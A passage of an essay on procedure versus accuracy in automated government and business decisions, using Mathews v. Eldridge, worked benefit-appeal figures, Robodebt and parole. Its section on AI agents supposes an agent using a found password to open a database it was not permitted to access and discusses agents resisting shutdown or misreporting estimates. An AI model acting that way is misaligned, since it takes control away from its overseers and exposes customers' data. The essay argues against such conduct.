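- the government's interest, including the money and work the safeguard would take.

Eldridge would get back pay if he won, so he stood to lose only his income during the wait, which could last more than a year. Powell accepted that this could be a serious hardship, but thought it was usually less serious than for welfare recipients, because disability benefits did not depend on being poor. A hearing also seemed less useful than in welfare cases, which often depended on whether a witness was telling the truth, because disability cases depended mostly on doctors' written reports. Finally, hearings cost money, which Powell warned might come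 "out of the pockets of the deserving", and most people would ask for one if their payments continued in the meantime.

The two sides could not agree on how often the agency was wrong. Among claimants who asked the agency to reconsider, lost and appealed again, 58.6% won. Of all denials, 12.2% were reversed. About three-quarters of those reversals happened when the agency reconsidered, which typically took two months, and leaving them out reduced the figure to 3.3%. Powell treated the figures as relevant but not decisive, partly because claimants could add new evidence on appeal, so a reversal did not prove that the original decision had been careless. None of the figures includes people who wrongly lost their benefits and never appealed. An agency that publishes a reversal rate for its AI system could choose among the same three ways of counting.

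The Court did not put its test into numbers, but the core of it is a comparison:

errors prevented × harm per error > cost of the safeguard

This applies Kaplow's calculation for a single claim to a whole programme. However, the Court used it only to decide whether to add a safeguard to a procedure that was already fairly good. The Court described the essence of due process as telling people the case against them and giving them a chance to answer it. Eldridge had both before his payments stopped, but the call-centre applicant had neither.

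### A hearing for everyone, or an appeal?

Suppose an agency uses software to end 100,000 people's benefits a year, and 10,000 of these decisions are wrong. Each wrong decision does $5,000 of harm. The agency could give all 100,000 people a hearing, costing $300 each, which would prevent 4,000 of the mistakes. Or it could hold hearings only for people who appeal. Suppose 20,000 do, and their appeals catch the same 4,000 mistakes.

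| | Hearing for everyone | Appeal on request |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings held | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Cost | $30 million | $6 million |
| Mistakes caught | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Harm prevented | $20 million | $20 million |
| Net result | −$10 million | +$14 million |

The estimate in the appeals column is optimistic. Hearings for everyone catch 40% of the mistakes. If appeals are no better at spotting a mistake, they can catch 4,000 only if all 10,000 people who wrongly lost their benefits appeal. If only half of them do, and the total number of appeals stays the same, appeals catch 2,000 mistakes and prevent $10 million of harm at a cost of $6 million. Appeals cover their cost as long as they catch at least 1,200 mistakes.

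Appeals also come after the payments have stopped, and back pay does not undo an eviction. If the wait accounts for $1,500 of the $5,000 harm from each mistake, catching 4,000 mistakes on appeal prevents $14 million of harm instead of $20 million. A longer wait strengthens the case for holding a hearing before payments stop.

On the other hand, holding a hearing before stopping benefits may mean paying people until the hearing takes place. If benefits are $1,000 a month and hearings take a month to arrange, the agency would pay $90 million to the 90,000 people who are no longer entitled to benefits, three times the cost of the hearings. The Court counted such payments as a cost. The money isn't entirely wasted, because it goes to people who may badly need it, but the agency can't spend it on anyone else.

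### What would fair treatment have to be worth?

The comparison leaves out two things. One is the value of fair treatment itself, which on the dignity argument an official owes people whatever the result. The other is the effect on use, since a safeguard can improve decisions overall by persuading staff to use a good tool. Adding both gives:

(errors prevented × harm per error) + (people treated fairly × value of fair treatment) + gain from greater use > cost

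The gain from greater use is zero if caseworkers have to use the software anyway, and it can be negative if the safeguard leads people to use a bad tool. The number of errors prevented is negative if reviewers introduce more errors than they correct.

In the example, hearings for everyone cost $10 million more than the harm they prevent. They pass the test only if fair treatment is worth more than $100 to each of the 100,000 people.

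But the agency should also compare hearings for everyone with appeals. Hearings for everyone cost $24 million more and catch no more mistakes, on the optimistic assumption that everyone who wrongly lost their benefits would appeal. They are then the better choice only if a hearing is worth more than its full price of $300 to each of the 80,000 people who would not have asked for one. If only half of those who wrongly lost their benefits would appeal, hearings for everyone catch 2,000 more mistakes, and a hearing has to be worth more than only $175 to each of those 80,000 people. Hearings for everyone therefore make most sense when the people who most need an appeal are least likely to ask for one, for example because they are ill or cannot understand the letter.

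Nobody knows how much fair treatment is worth. Surveys can measure how much people like having a hearing, but people might like a sham hearing just as much. Someone who thinks a hearing is a right may refuse to put a dollar value on it. But claimants also have a strong claim not to lose their benefits by mistake, and spending $24 million on better medical evidence might protect more of them from that than holding 80,000 hearings that nobody requested.

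Cheap safeguards are much easier to justify. If a letter giving reasons costs $2, sending 100,000 of them costs $200,000. Preventing 40 of the 10,000 mistakes would cover that cost, even if fair treatment itself is worth nothing.

### Conditions that favour procedure

An agency often lacks the figures for this calculation, and sometimes nobody could supply them. When the figures are missing, four conditions make it reasonable to put procedure first.

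One condition for putting procedure first is that there is no agreed correct answer. Overseers cannot count the errors they prevent if people disagree about what an error is, as when an employer chooses between forty capable applicants. The employer can still give reasons, apply the same rule to everyone and listen to objections. This condition is easy to overuse, though, because hiring software can also make plain mistakes, such as misreading a licence.

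Who can see the mistake also matters. A claimant may know that the wages on her file belong to someone else, while an auditor sees only the false record. Asking her may be the only practical way to find the error. This fits the Court's view that hearings are less useful when a doctor's report already contains the important facts. But, as with credit reports, people can rarely spot a bad prediction.

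Oversight should put more weight on procedure when it covers power that people cannot opt out of. Lazar argues that good results alone do not give officials the right to govern. People whom the state fines or imprisons also never agreed to how it makes those decisions.

People may also have no way to leave, even when nobody compels them to stay. A borrower who dislikes one bank's software can try another bank, and the first bank loses a customer. A driver who depends on a single app for work has no such option, nor does a job seeker if every employer in town uses the same screening software. The company then has less reason to fix its mistakes, and the people affected need another way to challenge those mistakes.

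### Conditions that favour performance

If people can soon check a system's results, they do not need to rely on explanations or hearings to learn whether it works. They can compare its record with the alternatives. But the check has to cover everyone, including the applicants an employer rejects.

Small losses of accuracy matter much more when mistakes cause grave physical harm. Suppose a safeguard causes one extra mistake per 10,000 people. If a mistake does $5,000 of harm, the average loss is 50 cents per person, and a modest gain in fairness could easily justify the safeguard. If the mistake is a missed cancer and the harm is equivalent to $1 million, the average loss is $100 per person. The safeguard may still be worth having, but its supporters need much better evidence.

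Sometimes no individual has a claim at stake. When a city uses software to time its traffic lights, the software makes no decisions about particular people, so there is no one to notify and no personal file to correct. Residents may still want to know who chose to favour cars over buses, but that question is about public rules, not anyone's right to a hearing.

There is no formula for combining these conditions. When they conflict, it often helps to split the decision into parts, because predicting a fact and deciding what to do about it may need different kinds of oversight.

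### Five decisions

| Decision | What should come first | What the other aim still requires |
|---|---|---|
| Storm forecasts | Performance | Reasons for any evacuation order |
| Cancer screening | Performance in reading scans | The patient's consent to treatment |
| Hiring | Procedure in choosing between capable applicants | Evidence that the software predicts job performance |
| Benefit fraud | Procedure before any penalty | Tests of the software before its first use |
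| Parole | Procedure in deciding on release | A risk score tested on similar prisoners |

Storm forecasting is the clearest case for putting performance first. Within days, anyone can compare a forecast with the storm's path, and a bad forecast can cost lives. Nobody is entitled to a particular forecast, so a weather service should use the model that predicts best, even if no one can fully explain how it works. An evacuation order is different because it forces people to leave home, so officials owe residents a reason and a way to report problems, such as someone who can't be moved safely.

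A person screened for cancer has a claim to good care, and above all she needs her scan to be read correctly. Follow-up tests soon show whether a suspicious scan was a false alarm, although a missed cancer may take years to appear. A hospital should therefore require a radiologist to check the software only if the two together find cancer more reliably than the software alone. They may not, because radiologists sometimes follow the software's bad suggestions. Procedure matters more after a diagnosis, because it is for the patient to decide whether another year of life is worth the side effects of treatment, and she needs an explanation to do so.

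The case for putting procedure first in hiring is mixed. Applicants can usually apply elsewhere, and an employer does not govern them. But there is often no single right choice, and applicants can spot mistakes that the employer cannot. Human review also takes time. Spending ten minutes on each of 10,000 applications takes about 1,670 hours, or most of a year for one recruiter, while reviewing 500 appeals at the same rate takes about 83 hours. So it seems reasonable to require notice, a short reason and an appeal for everyone, and to require human review of every application only for smaller or more important appointments. The employer should also have to show that its software predicts job performance, because appeals cannot fix a test that measures nothing useful.

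Benefit fraud cases meet three of the conditions for putting procedure first. Claimants often know facts that the agency lacks, the agency has compulsory power, and claimants have no other agency to turn to. Software can reasonably choose whose records to examine first, as long as being chosen places little burden on the person. Before the agency stops payments or demands money, it should tell the claimant what it suspects and hear her answer.

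Australia's Robodebt scheme shows why fair procedure is not enough. Sheehy and Ng report in *The Challenges of AI Decision-Making in Government and Administrative Law* that the scheme miscalculated the debts of more than 450,000 people, some of whom lost their homes or killed themselves. Claimants did not know that software had calculated the debts and assumed that officials had checked them. Notice and a hearing would have helped many of them, but the fault was in the method. The government could have found it by testing the method on past cases, whereas 450,000 separate hearings would have been a slow and cruel way to find it.

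Parole is the hardest of the five. The state has complete power over the prisoner, which favours procedure, but releasing a violent person by mistake could lead to someone's death, which favours performance. As with bail, the results can be checked only for people who are released. People also disagree about how much risk justifies keeping someone in prison.

Oversight should treat the parts of a parole decision separately. The estimate of how likely a prisoner is to reoffend should be judged on performance, and a parole board should not use a score that nobody has tested on similar prisoners. Lawmakers should decide how much risk to accept, because they answer to the public. The prisoner should then have a hearing where he can correct the facts and raise what the score left out. Board members may overrule a good score for bad reasons, as most of the bail judges did, so the board should record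 each override and check later whether the overrides that released people turned out well.

### AI agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out a multi-step task, such as moving a company's records to a new database, with little supervision. Agents raise a similar question of whether to obey a rule when breaking it would get the job done better.

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models. The draft's overriding aim is for humans to keep meaningful control of AI (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). A model must fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). The draft also bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs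 slowdown*).

Suppose an agent has no permission to open a customer database but finds an old password that works. In 99 cases out of 100, using it would save $200 of staff time. In the other case, it would expose customers' records and cost $50,000. Over 100 cases, using the password saves $19,800 but costs $50,000, so the rule against unauthorized access is worth keeping for its results alone.

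If a leak cost only $10,000, the same calculation would favour breaking the rule. But if the agent estimates these figures itself, the rule restrains it only when it already agrees. People can't yet be sure that an agent's estimates are accurate or that it reports them honestly. They may also never find out about a workaround that goes well, so they can't count on checking its results soon. If the agent instead stops and reports the problem, a person can grant permission or change the rule, so a bad rule does much less harm.

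Microsoft's rule is procedural, but it does not guarantee procedural fairness. It protects the authority of whoever controls the agent, who may have given it unfair rules. It helps the people the agent makes decisions about only when those rules include safeguards for them. For example, a benefits office might tell an agent to finish 1,000 reviews by Friday, even though claimants have ten days to reply. Under Microsoft's rule, the agent would have to miss the deadline.

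The strongest case for exceptions involves grave physical harm. When an agent orders medicines for a hospital, a spending limit might block an urgent delivery. The hospital could write an emergency exception in advance and keep someone on call who can approve others. If nobody could answer in time, the hospital should reconsider giving the agent that job.

Nobody knows yet how well the rule would work. Woollacott reports that Microsoft is not using the draft to train its models and plans to publish a revised version in late 2026 to guide their development from 2027.

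### Ways to avoid choosing

Often an organisation can improve both procedure and performance. The simplest way is to require a minimum level of accuracy before anyone uses a system, and then give people a right to appeal against the mistakes that remain. If the agency in the example had to halve its error rate before using the software, it would prevent 5,000 mistakes and $25 million of harm a year, which is more than hearings for everyone would prevent. Appeals would still be worthwhile. If they caught 40% of the remaining 5,000 mistakes, they would prevent $10 million of harm and cost at most the same $6 million.

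A minimum standard has to limit both wrongly ending benefits and wrongly continuing them, or an agency could meet it by never ending anyone's benefits. It also requires an agreed way to identify correct decisions, so it suits decisions about benefits better than choices between capable job applicants. The EU's AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy but sets no numerical minimum.

Sheehy and Ng propose another combination for government benefits. Their "Golden Rule" would let AI approve a claim, but a human would have to review every refusal. A separate body would monitor the system and check that it is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match reality. For example, about 80% of the people it gives an 80% chance of being eligible should be eligible.

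The rule directs human effort to the decisions where a mistake hurts a claimant most. In the example, reviewing all 100,000 decisions on paper at $50 each would cost $5 million, and would pay for itself by catching 1,000 mistakes. It would catch far fewer if reviewers just agreed with the software. Nobody would review wrongful approvals, so the monitoring body would have to sample them.

Appeals do more good if the agency also uses them to find similar mistakes in old cases. Suppose 500 successful appeals all reveal that the software wrongly treats late medical reports as missing. The agency searches its files and finds another 1,000 people who wrongly lost their benefits for this reason but never appealed. Restoring their benefits prevents up to another $5 million of harm, and fixing the software protects next year's claimants.

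*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes using AI to make government decisions both better and easier to check. It argues that American government has been stuck in a "capability-accountability trap" since 1887. Government needs experts to handle complex problems, but courts, lawmakers and the public struggle to understand what the experts do. The law responded by requiring records, reasons and disclosure, and as these requirements accumulated, they made government slow and hard to understand. For example, a recent change to one number in an air-quality standard took three years, drew 700,000 comments and needed a 200-page preamble.

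Caputo thinks AI could help agencies process large numbers of claims while helping courts and the public examine the decisions. The law would need three additions:

- a dossier on each AI system, recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions;
- a rule on when an update changes a system so much that the agency must go through a new legal process;
- a standard under which courts give more weight to an agency's decisions if it has properly audited its AI.

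An agency can reuse one audit across many decisions, so the cost of oversight need not rise with every claim. A $2 million audit would add $20 to the cost of each of the 100,000 decisions in the example. But it would not give any claimant a new decision, and its value would depend on how well it was done. If courts had trusted audits as poor as some of those in New York, they would have protected systems that nobody had properly tested. Caputo accepts that agencies would need testing and legal safeguards suited to each use, and considers using AI to check whether decisions are correct more speculative.

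The argument is most persuasive on cost. In the example, hearings for everyone become worthwhile once they cost less than $200 each, even if fair treatment has no value of its own. If AI could hold them for $50 each, they would cost $5 million, less than the $6 million for 20,000 human appeals at $300 each. They would still be worthwhile if they caught only 2,000 mistakes instead of 4,000. But if the AI listened politely and never changed a decision, the agency would be spending $5 million on fake hearings that many people would consider an insult.
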